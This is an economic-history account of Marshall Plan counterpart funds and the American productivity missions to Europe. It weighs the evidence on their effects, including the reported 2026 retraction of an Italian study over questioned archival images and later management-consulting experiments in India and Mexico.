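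The ECA also used its veto to influence French policy. In September 1948 it released 45 billion francs only after parliament had passed new taxes and limited bank credit. That December it released 25 billion more to repay the Bank of France, on condition that the legal limit on the government's borrowing from the bank fell from 200 billion francs to 175 billion. The French asked for a promise of counterpart worth $1 billion for all of 1949, but the Americans refused to commit that far ahead. Inflation had largely stopped by the end of 1949. Sliger attributes this partly to the ECA's pressure, but he relied heavily on the ECA's own publications, and the French government had its own reasons to want stable prices.

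In West Germany the ECA released almost no money in the first year, and the little it did release went to transporting relief parcels. The first large release came in September 1949, more than a year after the currency reform. It included 50 million marks in loans to Ruhr coal mines, 44 million for a power station that would end West Berlin's dependence on electricity from the Soviet sector, and 40 million for railways. Farmers received loans too. Loans had one advantage over gifts for reconstruction, since repayments could finance other projects. The largest single use of the money was 492 million marks to pay German exporters for goods that other European countries had received under the conditional aid scheme.

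Italy had the longest quarrel with the ECA. Its government had stopped severe inflation in 1947 by restricting credit, and it wanted to balance the budget and build up reserves. The ECA wanted it to invest the lira funds and put people to work. In December 1948 the agency threatened to cut the year's aid from $601 million to $583 million because Italy's reserves were growing too fast. It then threatened a further cut of $85 million for the second year and froze the lira funds until July 1949.

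The ECA had a better case for more investment in Italy than it would have had in Britain, because new investment could employ some of Italy's idle workers. The Italian government had reasons to resist, since it had only just restored confidence in the lira and had political reasons to protect middle-class savings. From late 1949 it changed course, partly under American pressure, putting money into steel, engineering, cars and chemicals and creating a ten-year development fund for the south. In 1950–51 counterpart funds supplied about 16 percent of the state's income.

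The American share was small but useful to the United States. By April 1950 the ECA had spent more than $40 million of it on scarce materials such as rubber, bauxite and industrial diamonds, many of them from European colonies. One senator wanted to raise the share for such purchases from 5 percent to 25 percent, but the Senate rejected the proposal by a comfortable margin.

Rearmament then changed how governments used the rest. The Mutual Security Act of 1951 required European governments to spend counterpart funds worth at least $500 million on military production, construction and equipment. In the year to June 1952, Britain used about half of its released funds to retire debt and most of the remainder for military purposes.

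## How did the productivity missions work, and what did the visitors bring home?

A productivity mission usually took a dozen or more Europeans from a single industry to the United States for about six weeks, and they wrote a report when they got home. The visitors found few technical secrets and mostly saw methods they already knew being used much more heavily. They came back believing that their own industries could produce far more, but found it harder to persuade other people at home.

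The 1948 Act allowed the ECA to supply technical information, but at first neither the Americans nor the Europeans planned to do much about productivity. That changed within months, largely because one official toured British factories.

### Silberman's factory tour

James Silberman, an economist who had visited 1,900 American plants, ran the division of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that measured output per worker. In 1948 he worried that Europeans would spend Marshall money on rebuilding inefficient factories as they had been. He went to see for himself, spending four weeks in 35 British factories before going on to France (Gottwald, 1999, *The Anglo-American Council on Productivity*).

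In the mass-production industries, most British factories used one and a half to five times as much labour per unit as American ones. Silberman saw machines running off belts from a central motor, few power tools and hardly any forklift trucks. Workers filed, drilled and polished by hand where Americans used machines. In factories that made small batches to order, however, he found little difference in equipment or productivity between the two countries.

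He was especially concerned about how British managers chose new equipment. Even large plants bought general-purpose machines, which suited short runs of many products, and he thought this was because their managers had never seen a well-organised production line. If so, aid money would buy more machines of the same kind and keep productivity low for years. Managers needed to see American factories before they ordered equipment.

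Silberman's tour was not a statistical survey, and the Board of Trade, the British ministry for industry, helped him choose the factories. His claim that American-owned plants in Britain did no better than British ones conflicts with a later study by the economist John Dunning. But his main finding did not rest on the tour alone, since the Board's own statistician, Laszlo Rostas, had already found a large gap. *BLS and the Marshall Plan* (Wasser and Dolfman, 2005) reports that Silberman and his colleague Kenneth Van Auken reached similar conclusions after visiting 16 French factories.

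### The Anglo-American Council on Productivity

Silberman spoke freely about what he had seen to more than 45 senior people in British government, industry, unions and universities. Some checked his examples and found that he knew his subject. Others were furious. An American embassy official asked him to retract his statements, but he refused. British officials were most alarmed that he might repeat them to Congress, where opponents of the Marshall Plan could say that American taxpayers were subsidising inefficiency.

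In July 1948 Paul Hoffman, head of the ECA, told the British ambassador that dollars without higher productivity would help only for a time. On 26 July, after three hours of talks with Hoffman in Paris, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Stafford Cripps, announced plans for a joint council. Members of Parliament were indignant that he had told the press abroad before telling them, and some called the plan an affront to British dignity. Nearly fifty years later, Silberman claimed that Hoffman had held back Britain's monthly aid until Cripps agreed. This is only his recollection, but British government papers from 1948 show that fear of losing aid was a strong reason for accepting.

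The Anglo-American Council on Productivity was formed in September 1948, with no seats for either government. Its thirteen British members represented employers' organisations and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions. Five of the nine Americans came from industry and four from unions. Philip Reed, the chairman of General Electric, led the American side, and Victor Reuther of the United Auto Workers soon joined him.

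Four of the council's five committees achieved little. One of the four was supposed to determine how far British productivity lagged behind America's, but its members decided they lacked the resources. This left the council without an agreed baseline for judging its work.

The committee on plant visits did much more. Between March 1949 and June 1952, it sent 66 teams, with 956 members, to nearly 2,000 American plants and other businesses. Forty-seven teams studied a single industry, such as coal mining or cakes and biscuits. The other 19 studied activities common to many industries, such as packaging, plant maintenance and training supervisors.

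### The footwear team

An industry's trade association applied to the council for a team, and the council put it in touch with a union official. Employers and unions then nominated about fifteen managers, technicians and workers from different firms. The United States refused entry to anyone with communist connections.

The footwear industry chose ten managers and seven union representatives for its mission. One of them was James Crawford, president of the National Union of Boot and Shoe Operatives, who had sat on a government inquiry into the industry in 1946. British shoemakers already knew a good deal about American practice. They leased most of their machinery from companies under American control, and their managers had visited American factories for years. Yet they produced only half as many shoes per hour of labour as the Americans.

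The members drew up a long list of topics and a set of forms for recording what they saw. They also sent their hosts a brochure with each member's photograph and special interests. Teams from other industries prepared by touring British factories, often for the first time. The meat-packing team was surprised that firms let competitors in.

The footwear team spent one day at each American factory. Its members toured the plant together, split up to look at particular departments, and met the senior executive at the end of the day. They also went to the National Shoe Fair in Chicago, a management conference in New York, and lectures in St Louis and Boston on cost control, personnel and design. This programme was typical. Most teams visited about eighteen plants in six weeks, but travel and meetings took up about 70 percent of their time.

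In a day, the team could study a factory's layout and question its managers, but could hardly time its operations. It took the figure for the gap in output per hour from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and used its visits mainly to explain the gap. The team's report, which the council published in October 1951, gave 55 reasons for the American lead and 31 recommendations. Its 190 pages included factory layouts, union agreements, profit-sharing plans and job-grading schemes.

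The team wanted British manufacturers to make fewer styles, simplify their designs, plan production in more detail and improve the flow of work through the factory. It also suggested that manufacturers and shops estimate the year's demand together, so that factories would get steadier orders. But the members doubted that copying American machines and methods would be enough. They wrote that managers and workers also needed a different attitude to production, which they considered more important than any machine.

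Almost every team reached the same conclusion about attitudes, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the teams heard similar briefings, met hosts eager to impress them, and hardly ever reported faults in American factories. American workers also had more to gain from higher earnings. John Harriss, a consultant, told a footwear conference that the American was saving for a new car, not a new bicycle.

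The council sent every firm in the industry a free copy of each report and expected team members to speak at meetings for up to two years afterwards. Crawford said that his union's leaders had no doubt about the need for higher productivity, but that not all the members agreed. The British Productivity Council, which succeeded the Anglo-American Council, reviewed the industry in July 1953. It described improvements at 28 shoe manufacturers but found that most of the industry was still wary of modern management methods.

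### The methods that visitors saw

The teams recommended much the same methods whatever their industry. Three of these methods became known as the three S's: simplification (making fewer varieties), standardisation (using common parts and sizes) and specialisation (keeping each factory to a few products).

Long production runs raise productivity mainly by reducing the time workers lose when they switch products. Suppose a shoe factory has a machine that makes 100 pairs an hour and takes an hour to reset for each new style. In a 40-hour week with 20 styles, the operator spends 20 hours resetting it and makes 2,000 pairs. With four styles, the same operator makes 3,600 pairs without working any faster. Some American clothing manufacturers turned down orders outside their normal range to protect their long runs.

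Work study offered savings even where the product stayed the same. It combined method study, which looks for a simpler way to do a job, with time study, which sets how long the job should take. Managers used the times to plan output and set piece rates. At G. B. Britton, a British maker of men's shoes, output in the making room, where workers join uppers to soles, rose from 1.5 pairs per hour of labour in 1948 to 2.9 in 1954, and the workers' earnings rose substantially. The British Productivity Council credited time study, but it published the case to promote the technique. The mission may also have contributed little to the rise, because the period began three years before the footwear report appeared.

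American materials handling impressed nearly every team. By one contemporary estimate, moving materials between stages of manufacture accounted for 15 to 85 percent of production costs. In Britain people did most of this work by hand, which a British trade journal called the "hernia method". American factories used conveyors, pallets and forklift trucks, which also saved space because workers could stack goods higher.

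American firms also controlled their costs more closely. Managers set a standard for the labour and materials a job should take, then compared it with what the job used. This let them find the department where costs were rising without waiting for the annual accounts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used such records to write Factory Performance Reports, which gave the hours of labour an American plant needed for each product, department and important operation. The reports also described the plant's equipment, layout and staffing. A European manager could compare the figures with those of a similar factory at home and see which departments lagged furthest behind.

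The bureau wrote these reports for manufacturers who already knew the industry, and warned that the reports would not teach a novice how to set up and run a plant. Similarly, the missions sent people who had spent years in their trades. Both the reports and the missions depended on skills the Europeans already had.

The teams also envied American supervisors. British firms tended to appoint foremen late in their working lives. American foremen were often at the start of a management career, with good pay, real authority and specialists to help them. Several teams recommended better training and higher status for British foremen.

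Little of this was new. The materials handling team saw hardly any equipment that surprised them. A mission sent to the United States by British cotton manufacturers in 1944 had returned with similar advice. Graham Hutton, an economist whom the council asked to summarise the reports, concluded that American industry had no production secrets. The missions added first-hand testimony from British managers and workers, which was harder to dismiss than criticism from an American official.

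### What firms copied, adapted and refused

Some British firms acted quickly. The steel founders, who make steel castings, had sent the first team in 1949. The ECA told Congress that one foundry had since cut its labour from 178 to 164 hours per ton of castings, a saving of 8 percent. Another had raised its output of cores, the sand shapes that form the hollows in a casting, from six to thirty-five sets per hour of labour. The ECA had a strong incentive to pick the best examples, and nobody could say how much these firms would have improved anyway. But managers who made changes were often unwilling to announce them, so some successes probably went unrecorded.

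More often, firms took the parts that suited them. Shoe manufacturers planned their production better, cut the number of designs and bought handling equipment. Work study did best in firms outside the traditional shoemaking districts. In those districts, employers and unions had not always wanted it. The furniture industry had about 4,000 firms, averaging about 30 workers each, and the British Productivity Council found its examples of progress there among twenty of the larger firms.

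The makers of cranes, printing machinery and confectionery decided not to propose teams, and the plywood industry could not get its firms and unions to agree. The Americans also initially refused teams from the dyestuffs and chemical industries, although a team from heavy chemicals eventually went.

Gottwald blames the weak British response mainly on owner-managers who knew little about production and disliked change. He relies heavily on American aid files, interviews with Silberman, and reports by people who had volunteered to learn from the United States. But he also gives a simpler reason, which is that British manufacturers had full order books and a government committed to full employment, so they had little to fear from more efficient competitors.

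In France, the missions helped weaken a tradition of secrecy. Silberman had noticed in 1948 that French managers would not visit one another's factories or let rivals into their own. According to an account from about three years into the Marshall Plan, which Wasser and Dolfman quote, team members now toured each other's plants, usually for the first time, before they left for the United States. They could learn from these tours even if they adopted nothing American.

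Danish visitors had different interests. Bjerrum Fossat (2018), in *American Lessons in Mass Production and Mass Consumption*, counts 218 agricultural experts, about a third of all Danish participants, who usually stayed for four to six weeks. Another 81 young farmers worked on American farms for about a year. Danish shopkeepers studied self-service stores. Bjerrum Fossat finds that the American model of prosperity appealed strongly to Danes in every part of the economy, from farming to retail, but that they also contested it. A trade union delegation called its 1950 book *America Is Different*, while the industrialists' federation published *We Can Learn from American Industry* in 1952.

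### Objections and selective borrowing

Unions objected first to the choice of team members. They complained that employers packed the teams with managers and sometimes tried to fill union places with people who were not union members. The Foundry Workers' Union, which had many communist members, put forward its own candidates for the steel founding team. When the employers refused them, the union published a rival report, and the TUC censured it for doing so. The historian Anthony Carew has argued that employers dominated many teams, so their unanimous reports gave management's view. Gottwald replies that these same teams were scathing about British management. That suggests employers did not simply dictate the conclusions, but the teams could still have overlooked what workers stood to lose.

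Workers had good reason to ask who would benefit from these methods. A conveyor that saved labour could eliminate someone's job, and managers could use time study to make people work faster for the same pay. The TUC sent a team of ten union officials, who advised unions to accept scientific management as inevitable and learn enough about it to prevent abuses. The TUC then ran one-week courses on time study, costing and factory organisation for union officials and shop stewards.

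Employers had their own objections, and the Chancellor's advisers had prepared similar ones before he met Hoffman in 1948. The advisers said that American methods suited mass markets and products that British consumers might not want, and that Britain had too little steel and too few dollars to re-equip its factories quickly. They agreed that some industries could learn from the Americans, but thought Britain should decide what to borrow.

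The argument from small markets had some force. A factory that makes twenty machines a year to order can't gain much from a production line, and Silberman himself had found little difference between the two countries in that kind of work. In 1949 only a quarter of British manufacturing establishments with more than ten workers employed over a hundred. Still, manufacturers had some control over how many varieties they offered. In the American paving brick trade, fewer than a fifth of the listed varieties accounted for more than four-fifths of sales. A British manufacturer with a similar range could have dropped many products without losing many customers.

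Firms short of capital had good reason to delay buying machines, but many American improvements needed little money. Firms could rearrange a workshop, divide up jobs, make simple holding devices or keep better accounts without waiting for steel or dollars.

Some American evidence also supported keeping local methods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had studied wartime aircraft factories and found that they could build identical planes in different ways with about the same output per hour of labour. One factory might do most of the work on a single line, while another assembled sections of the plane first. The choice often depended on a company's buildings and traditions. A European firm could therefore raise its productivity without copying an American layout.

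Tiratsoo and Tomlinson (1997), in *Exporting the "Gospel of Productivity"*, accept that some American techniques did not fit British conditions. But they conclude that British reluctance owed more to hostile attitudes and institutional obstacles than to careful judgement of what would work. This seems right for the cheaper methods. Borrowing selectively was sensible, but it required firms to examine a method before rejecting it, and many never did.

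### Productivity centres, rearmament and the European agency

The ECA had hoped that the British reports would lead to rapid change. In September 1949, when little had changed, Silberman proposed a nine-point programme to send American production experts into British factories, answer technical questions by post and distribute digests of the American trade press. He thought it could cut manufacturing costs by 5 to 20 percent within two years. British officials took parts of it as another criticism of their industry, and the government planned to spread the services among several already overworked agencies.

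In 1950 the ECA pressed each country to set up a national productivity centre to coordinate visits, training and advice. The centres would carry on after the Marshall Plan ended. A country that refused could lose its technical assistance. The French government needed little persuasion, since it had begun planning a national productivity drive with employers and unions on its own initiative. Eleven countries eventually took part. The ECA also paid for new equipment and management training at more than 24 pilot plants, whose owners agreed to use American methods and cooperate with their workers.

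Gottwald, drawing on the historian Jacqueline McGlade, explains that the ECA at first saw unions as the main source of resistance but later decided that owners and managers were the bigger obstacle. It therefore offered Europeans long management courses at American universities.

McGlade also traces how military aims became more important. The Pentagon was already pressing for more arms production before the Korean War made it urgent. Some American manufacturers had begun to fear European competition and became less willing to receive visitors. Later aid officials were prepared to cut civilian productivity work in favour of production for NATO, the Western military alliance. They also encouraged American companies to invest in European arms production, assuming this would modernise civilian industry as well. This was doubtful because rearmament raised output but took workers and investment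 away from other industries without making production more efficient.

Civilian work continued. In March 1953 the OEEC's seventeen members founded the European Productivity Agency as a semi-independent part of the organisation. Boel (2003), in *The European Productivity Agency and Transatlantic Relations, 1953-1961*, describes it as an American idea funded mainly by the United States. An American official wrote in 1954 that the wider productivity programme was meant to replace Europe's restrictive habits with "dynamic and expanding free and competitive enterprise".

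The European Productivity Agency (EPA) worked with the national centres and promoted management education, but its members disagreed over whether it should lead the centres or simply pass information between them. It also ran programmes for trade unions and a development project in Sardinia. One of its bulletins included an imagined quote from a grateful European: "We got our stud bull through the EPA." The agency closed in 1961, when its parent organisation became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

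Historians disagree about how much such efforts mattered. Charles Maier argued that Americans promoted productivity to turn conflicts over wages and profits into technical problems, because a growing economy could give everyone more. Carew thinks this helped make European labour movements less radical while giving unions little real influence. Alan Milward doubted that the Americans had shaped events so strongly, because he thought European governments accepted the ideology of productivity only in the mid-1950s or later. Boel considers the agency's overall effect impossible to assess, but rejects the idea that its short life made it a failure.

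### Visitors and costs

The figures below come from official records and from historians who used them. They cover different periods and types of visitor, so they do not show which country took part most.

| Visitors to the United States | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| British council teams | 1949–52 | 956 |
| Britain and its overseas territories, all teams and experts | 1948–56 | 1,514 |
| France | First three years or so | about 700 |
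| Denmark | To the mid-1950s | about 650 |
| All European programmes | 1948 to March 1957 | nearly 19,000 |

The Danish total is an estimate based on Bjerrum Fossat's statement that the 218 agricultural experts made up about a third of participants. Wasser and Dolfman take the figure of nearly 19,000 from a 1958 report by the US aid agency, but elsewhere they give a total of 24,000 without saying when the count ended. American programmes continued until 1961, so later visitors may explain the difference.

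Estimates of the cost differ. The aid agency estimated that the United States spent about $60 million directly on technical assistance in Europe between 1948 and 1957. Wasser and Dolfman put the whole programme at $300 million, with one-third from the United States. By either estimate, the American share was equal to less than 1 percent of Marshall aid.

Technical assistance in Britain cost about $8 million over eight years. The United States paid roughly three-quarters of that and gave another $9 million to support the British Productivity Council. The Anglo-American Council's projects accounted for about $2 million, or some $2,100 per team member.

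At that price, the missions did not have to achieve much to be worthwhile. Silberman and Weiss (1992), in *Restructuring for productivity*, credited technical assistance with raising annual productivity growth in Western European industry from 1 percent to 4 percent or more. The Anglo-American Council was more cautious, admitting in its final report in 1952 that it lacked the facts to show what effect its work had had on British productivity.

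## Did the visits raise productivity?

On 1 December 2026 the *American Economic Review* retracted the best-known statistical study of the management visits, Michela Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019). The paper had reported that Italian firms performed better for at least fifteen years after sending their managers to the United States. The journal's editor lost confidence in the findings after a font specialist found modern digital text in images that Giorcelli had supplied as documents from the 1950s. Giorcelli, an economics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, contests the retraction.

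The retraction removes a study that seemed to measure the visits' effect against a proper comparison group, but it does not show that the visits failed. The other evidence from the period is much weaker. Recent experiments in India and Mexico show that management advice can raise a firm's productivity, but the advisers there worked with each firm for months, while a productivity mission typically spent a day in each American factory.

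### How the Italian study was meant to work

The visits are hard to evaluate because firms volunteered for them. A company that sent a manager across the Atlantic for six weeks was probably already ambitious and might have improved without the trip. Comparing it with a company that never applied would therefore overstate the benefit of the trip.

Giorcelli's design appeared to solve this problem. Giorcelli studied the Productivity Program, which ran from 1952 to 1958, mostly after the Marshall Plan had ended. The United States organised training trips for Italian managers and helped Italian companies obtain advanced American machines. Giorcelli's online appendix counts 6,065 firms eligible to apply in five pilot regions. According to the article, an unexpected budget cut then restricted the programme to five provinces: Vicenza, Pisa, Monza, Salerno and Palermo. Firms that had applied from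 elsewhere lost their chance to take part for a reason unrelated to how well they were run.

The political scientist Ansell (2026), in *Performing the Social Sciences*, explains why this was persuasive. According to the article, the included and excluded firms had similar numbers of employees, assets, productivity and ownership before the programme began. If they diverged afterwards, the programme was the likeliest cause. The basic calculation is simple:

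effect = change in included firms − change in excluded firms

Suppose productivity rose from 100 to 130 in the included firms and from 100 to 118 in the excluded firms. Both groups benefited from Italy's postwar boom, so the 30-point rise overstates the programme's effect. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 12 points. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without the programme, productivity in the included firms would have risen by as much as it did in the excluded firms.

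The article reported that firms whose managers had visited the United States kept improving relative to the excluded firms for at least fifteen years. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. Management training and machines worked better together than separately. These findings were attractive to anyone who believed that know-how outlasts equipment, and other researchers cited the article hundreds of times. *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*, a summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, presented the article as an answer to whether better management has lasting effects, which newer studies could not yet settle.

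### Davide Cantoni's comment

Davide Cantoni, an economic historian at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, first had doubts in 2023, when Giorcelli presented a different, unpublished study at a seminar there. He told the Italian news site Il Post that the results were perfect and the graphs very clear, but that it hadn't occurred to him that anyone might have falsified data (*C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico*, 2026). He then read the 2019 article and began checking it against its sources. The journal published his findings in December 2026, alongside the retraction notice.

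In a comment that shares the title of Giorcelli's article, *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Cantoni (2026) disputes the article's account of the programme's size. Giorcelli wrote that 1,275 managers could take part in study trips, but Cantoni thinks the number was probably about 360. If he is right, more than two-thirds of the trips in the article's account never happened. Most readers would not have found the larger number strange without checking the programme's own records, since Britain sent 956 people on its council's teams alone.

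Cantoni's objection about geography is more serious for the design. He searched the secondary literature, the archives and two official printed reports, from 1958 and 1960, and found no sign that the programme was limited to five provinces. Il Post points out that Monza did not become a province until 2004. Calling it one could be a slip, with the town's name used for the surrounding district, but the missing restriction is harder to explain. If firms throughout Italy could send managers, then no budget cut had excluded the firms in the comparison group. Some of them might have sent managers too, and others might have stayed at home because they weren't interested, so the calculation would have the self-selection problem it was supposed to avoid.

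Economists can sometimes correct such a mistake by regrouping the firms and repeating the analysis, but that requires knowing which firms took part, and Cantoni could not find the records. The article cited archives for the firms' balance sheets, loan applications and participation in the programme. He searched Italy's Central State Archive and the historical archives of the employers' federation Confindustria and the lender Istituto Mobiliare Italiano. Archives do lose and reclassify files, so a failed search is weaker evidence against the article than a document that contradicts it. But without the records, other researchers cannot confirm which firms were in either group.

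The journal forwarded these concerns to Giorcelli, who replied with images of what she described as the archival material. Cantoni then examined the lettering. In one document, apparently a firm's request to join a study trip, the text was aligned at both margins and the letters varied in width. An ordinary 1950s typewriter gave a narrow "i" as much room as a wide "m", and its lines ended unevenly. The images also contained curly quotation marks, while typewriters normally had straight ones.

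None of this is conclusive on its own, because a few specialised office machines of the period could vary their spacing. The match with a computer font is harder to explain. Cantoni reported that small imperfections in a letter recurred identically wherever that letter appeared, and that the letters matched "1942 Report", a free font that Johan Holmdahl released in 2001. Cantoni claims that the particular shadows and flaws match exactly. A general likeness would mean little, because the font was made to imitate old typing.

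### The journal's investigation

The journal began looking into the article in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026). According to an account of the retraction notice in UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (*Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues*, 2026), the editor asked Giorcelli whether some of the images were authentic. Her answers did not resolve the concerns, so the journal hired an independent font specialist to examine ten of the images.

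The specialist concluded that nine of the ten documents contained at least some text from the "modern, digital era", decades after the dates ascribed to them. For the tenth, the specialist found it "probable" that someone had replaced at least some of the text. The editor also looked for the original sources of two images, and neither matched what Giorcelli had provided.

This last check is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about lettering. Cantoni, the specialist and the editor used different evidence or methods, and all of them found serious problems. Their findings about the images mean that the documents offered as support for the article's data cannot be relied on for that purpose, though the findings do not by themselves establish how the data was produced.

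The findings also don't establish who altered the text or why. Il Post's headline and several commentators call the case fraud, but the journal said it retracted the paper because its editor had lost confidence in the results. UCLA declined to discuss the matter with the Daily Bruin, saying it wanted to protect its evaluation process. The university normally investigates only misconduct alleged to have occurred in the previous six years, but it makes exceptions, such as when a researcher has republished or cited the disputed work within that time. Giorcelli did not immediately reply to the newspaper, and her detailed case against the retraction is not public.

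### Giorcelli's other studies

Giorcelli has written several other studies on closely related subjects. The retraction notice covers only the 2019 article, of which she was the sole author, and there was no sign in the first week of December that any of the others had been retracted. But Il Post reported on 7 December that economists had begun to examine her other work and were raising doubts about it, mostly on X. She had not responded to them.

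One of these studies, Giorcelli and Bianchi's *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development* (2021), deals directly with Marshall aid. It compared Italian provinces that received different amounts of reconstruction money. It reported that where the grants allowed more modernisation of infrastructure, farm output rose more (especially for perishable crops), farmers invested more in labour-saving machines, and more firms entered industry. The effect on crops is plausible, since better roads get fruit to market before it rots. Later work on the Marshall Plan cites the paper, so its findings can turn up in accounts that look independent of it. Until someone checks the grants and the provincial figures against the original records, it is safer to leave the findings out of any estimate of what the aid achieved.

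In *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli studied Training Within Industry, a US government programme that taught management methods to firms in war production. They used data on all 11,575 firms that applied between 1940 and 1945. They reported that trained firms' sales were 5.3 percent higher after one year, 21.7 percent after eight and 16 percent after ten, and that the training also helped other companies in those firms' supply chains.

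Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, reran this paper's analysis for the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research. They reproduced the main results, and every estimate stayed statistically significant and about the same size when they changed the sample of firms and tried other statistical methods.

That is a good test of the calculations, but the replicators used the paper's own dataset. Suppose it gives a firm's 1950 sales as $2 million, while the firm's accounts give $1.6 million. Dropping some firms or changing the statistical method won't reveal the error, because each new calculation still relies on the dataset. If such errors ran through the whole dataset, the results could be consistent and still be false. To test for that, someone would have to pick firms at random and compare their archival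 records with the dataset.

Monasterio (2026), in *Como fui enganado por Michela Giorcelli*, makes the same point about the Italian study. Leo Monasterio, a Brazilian economist, once called the study "magnificent" in a lecture, but now thinks everything suggests its data were invented. Someone who knew the archives found the problem by checking them. Monasterio argues that the study's code and data could have been open, reproducible and auditable without raising any alarm, and that the AI models now used to recheck published papers would also have missed the problem.

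The problem also affects comparisons with countries outside the Marshall Plan. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, by Giorcelli and Li, examines Soviet help for 156 large industrial projects in China in the 1950s. Some plants got advanced Soviet machinery, and some got training for their engineers and production supervisors. The paper reports that the know-how had permanent effects. This closely resembles the Italian result, and before December 2026 a reader could reasonably have taken the two as confirming each other. They can no longer be used that way, and the rest of this account does not rely on any of these papers.

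### The remaining evidence from the 1950s

Apart from the Italian study, the direct evidence on the missions consists mainly of individual cases, participants' reports and officials' estimates. The cases show that some firms made large gains, but these accounts came from the British Productivity Council and the ECA, which had no reason to publicise firms that gained nothing from sending a manager to America.

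Silberman and Weiss's claim that technical assistance at least quadrupled productivity growth is much too strong for this evidence. Silberman had helped to create the programme, so he was not a neutral judge. More importantly, reconstruction was raising productivity anyway. A foundry that gets steady coal deliveries will produce more per worker even if none of its managers went on a visit.

The Anglo-American Council admitted that it couldn't measure its own effect. It had no agreed baseline, and it wrote its final report in 1952, before firms in many industries had had time to act on the recommendations.

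A new study could use the same idea as the Italian one. It would need a list of firms that wanted to send someone, including some that lost their places for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of berths or a late budget change. It would also need production records for both groups from before and after the visits, and other researchers would need access to both sets of records. Such a list may exist, because national productivity centres and aid missions produced a lot of paperwork, but British firms were reluctant to measure their own productivity, which makes suitable production records harder to obtain.

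### Experiments in India and Mexico

Economists can now test management advice by offering it to firms chosen by lottery and comparing them with firms that weren't chosen, instead of relying on historical accidents. The lottery makes the two groups comparable, as the budget cut was supposed to do in Italy, and researchers can observe the firms directly.

The best-known experiment began in 2008 among large cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues described it in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). The experiment covered 20 plants, and the researchers chose 14 at random for the full treatment. Consultants from a large international firm spent a month diagnosing problems in all 20 plants, then four months helping managers in the 14 treatment plants introduce 38 standard practices, such as servicing looms on a schedule, recording the causes of defects and tracking yarn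 stocks.

Adopting the practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, an impressive gain for five months of advice. The treated plants wove better cloth, wasted less time and held smaller stocks, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. The other six plants also got the diagnosis, so the experiment measured the value of help in making changes, beyond the diagnosis itself. But twenty plants is a small sample, and one or two unusual firms could have moved the average, so it is less certain that the gain was exactly 17 percent than that productivity rose.

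Bloom and his colleagues also asked why the owners had not already made such profitable changes. Their main explanation was a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of certain practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable. In 1948, Silberman had reached a similar conclusion about British managers.

The researchers returned in 2017 to see what had lasted. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still better managed than the control plants and still performed better. The most common explanations for dropping a practice included managers leaving and directors lacking time. The experiment therefore provides evidence of gains lasting most of a decade, which is what made the Italian study so attractive, but it also shows how much of the improvement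 depended on a few people staying in their jobs.

The Mexican trial was larger and tested a lighter form of help on smaller firms. For *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (2018), Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar offered subsidised consulting to 150 firms chosen at random from a sample of 432 in the state of Puebla. A consultant would meet the owner for about four hours a week for a year and work on whatever the firm most needed, often marketing, accounts or planning. Only a little over half of the 150 firms accepted.

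Productivity and the return on assets both rose. Five years after the programme, the firms in the treatment group employed about 50 percent more people than the control firms. The researchers took the employment figures from Mexico's social security records, so the result did not depend on interviews with owners, whose gratitude might have biased their answers. The effect is very large for a few hours of advice a week, and it would be unwise to expect the same elsewhere. The firms were small, so hiring a few people could produce a large percentage increase.

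Benefits can take longer to appear than they did in India. Higuchi, Mhede and colleagues (2020), in *Medium-Run Impacts of Management Training in Garment Clusters*, studied training for clothing makers in Vietnam and Tanzania. The firms improved once they had worked out which practices were useful and adapted them to their own operations, but their incomes took a few years to rise significantly. An evaluator who visited too early would have concluded that the training had failed, and the same could have been true in Britain in 1952.

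### How far the experiments apply to the missions

These experiments make it more plausible that the missions helped some firms, because they show that competition does not always force companies to adopt profitable methods. European managers in 1950 could also have been missing profitable improvements, and the gap between American and British output per hour suggests that many were.

The missions offered a different kind of help, however. In India, consultants came into the factory, identified its faults and stayed while the managers fixed them. British team members spent a day in each American factory they visited, then had to work out back in Britain what would work there. The nearest equivalents to the Indian consulting in the 1950s were the ECA's pilot plants and Silberman's proposal to send American experts into British works, so the Indian results are better evidence for those schemes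 than for the study tours.

Lack of information may also have been a smaller obstacle in Europe. British shoemakers knew a good deal about American practice before their mission left, and full order books gave them little reason to change. A visit could still change a manager's mind about what was possible, as many team members reported, but it couldn't increase the competition the firm faced.

The Indian follow-up is more discouraging about how the British council hoped to spread its teams' lessons. The new practices had often moved from a treated plant to other plants with the same owner, but there was little evidence that they had spread to other firms in the study, as the council needed its teams' lessons to do. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody in India was trying to persuade other firms, while the council sent its reports to every firm in the trade. Even so, most of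 the British footwear industry was still wary nearly two years after its team reported.

Even a gain as large as the Indian one would have left most of the productivity gap with the United States. If a British shoe factory made 50 pairs in the time an American one made 100, a 17 percent improvement would bring it to 58.5, closing about a sixth of the gap. This is only a rough guide, since the Indian measure of productivity takes account of capital as well as labour. The missions cost so little that they could have been an excellent use of money and still have made little difference to European productivity as a whole.

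The experimental results can't simply be scaled up to a national figure either. When a Mexican firm hires more people after receiving advice, some of its new business may come from competitors, in which case the country gains less than the firm does. The same would have been true of a British shoemaker that used American methods to take orders from local competitors.

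## How much of the recovery depended on American aid?

Western Europe would probably have recovered without Marshall aid, though later and with more hardship. The aid was too small to have paid for the recovery directly. Economists who trace its effect through investment mostly find that it added half a percentage point or less to annual growth. Larger estimates rest on claims that are harder to test, for example that a few imports kept whole industries running, or that American money helped governments end inflation and price controls.

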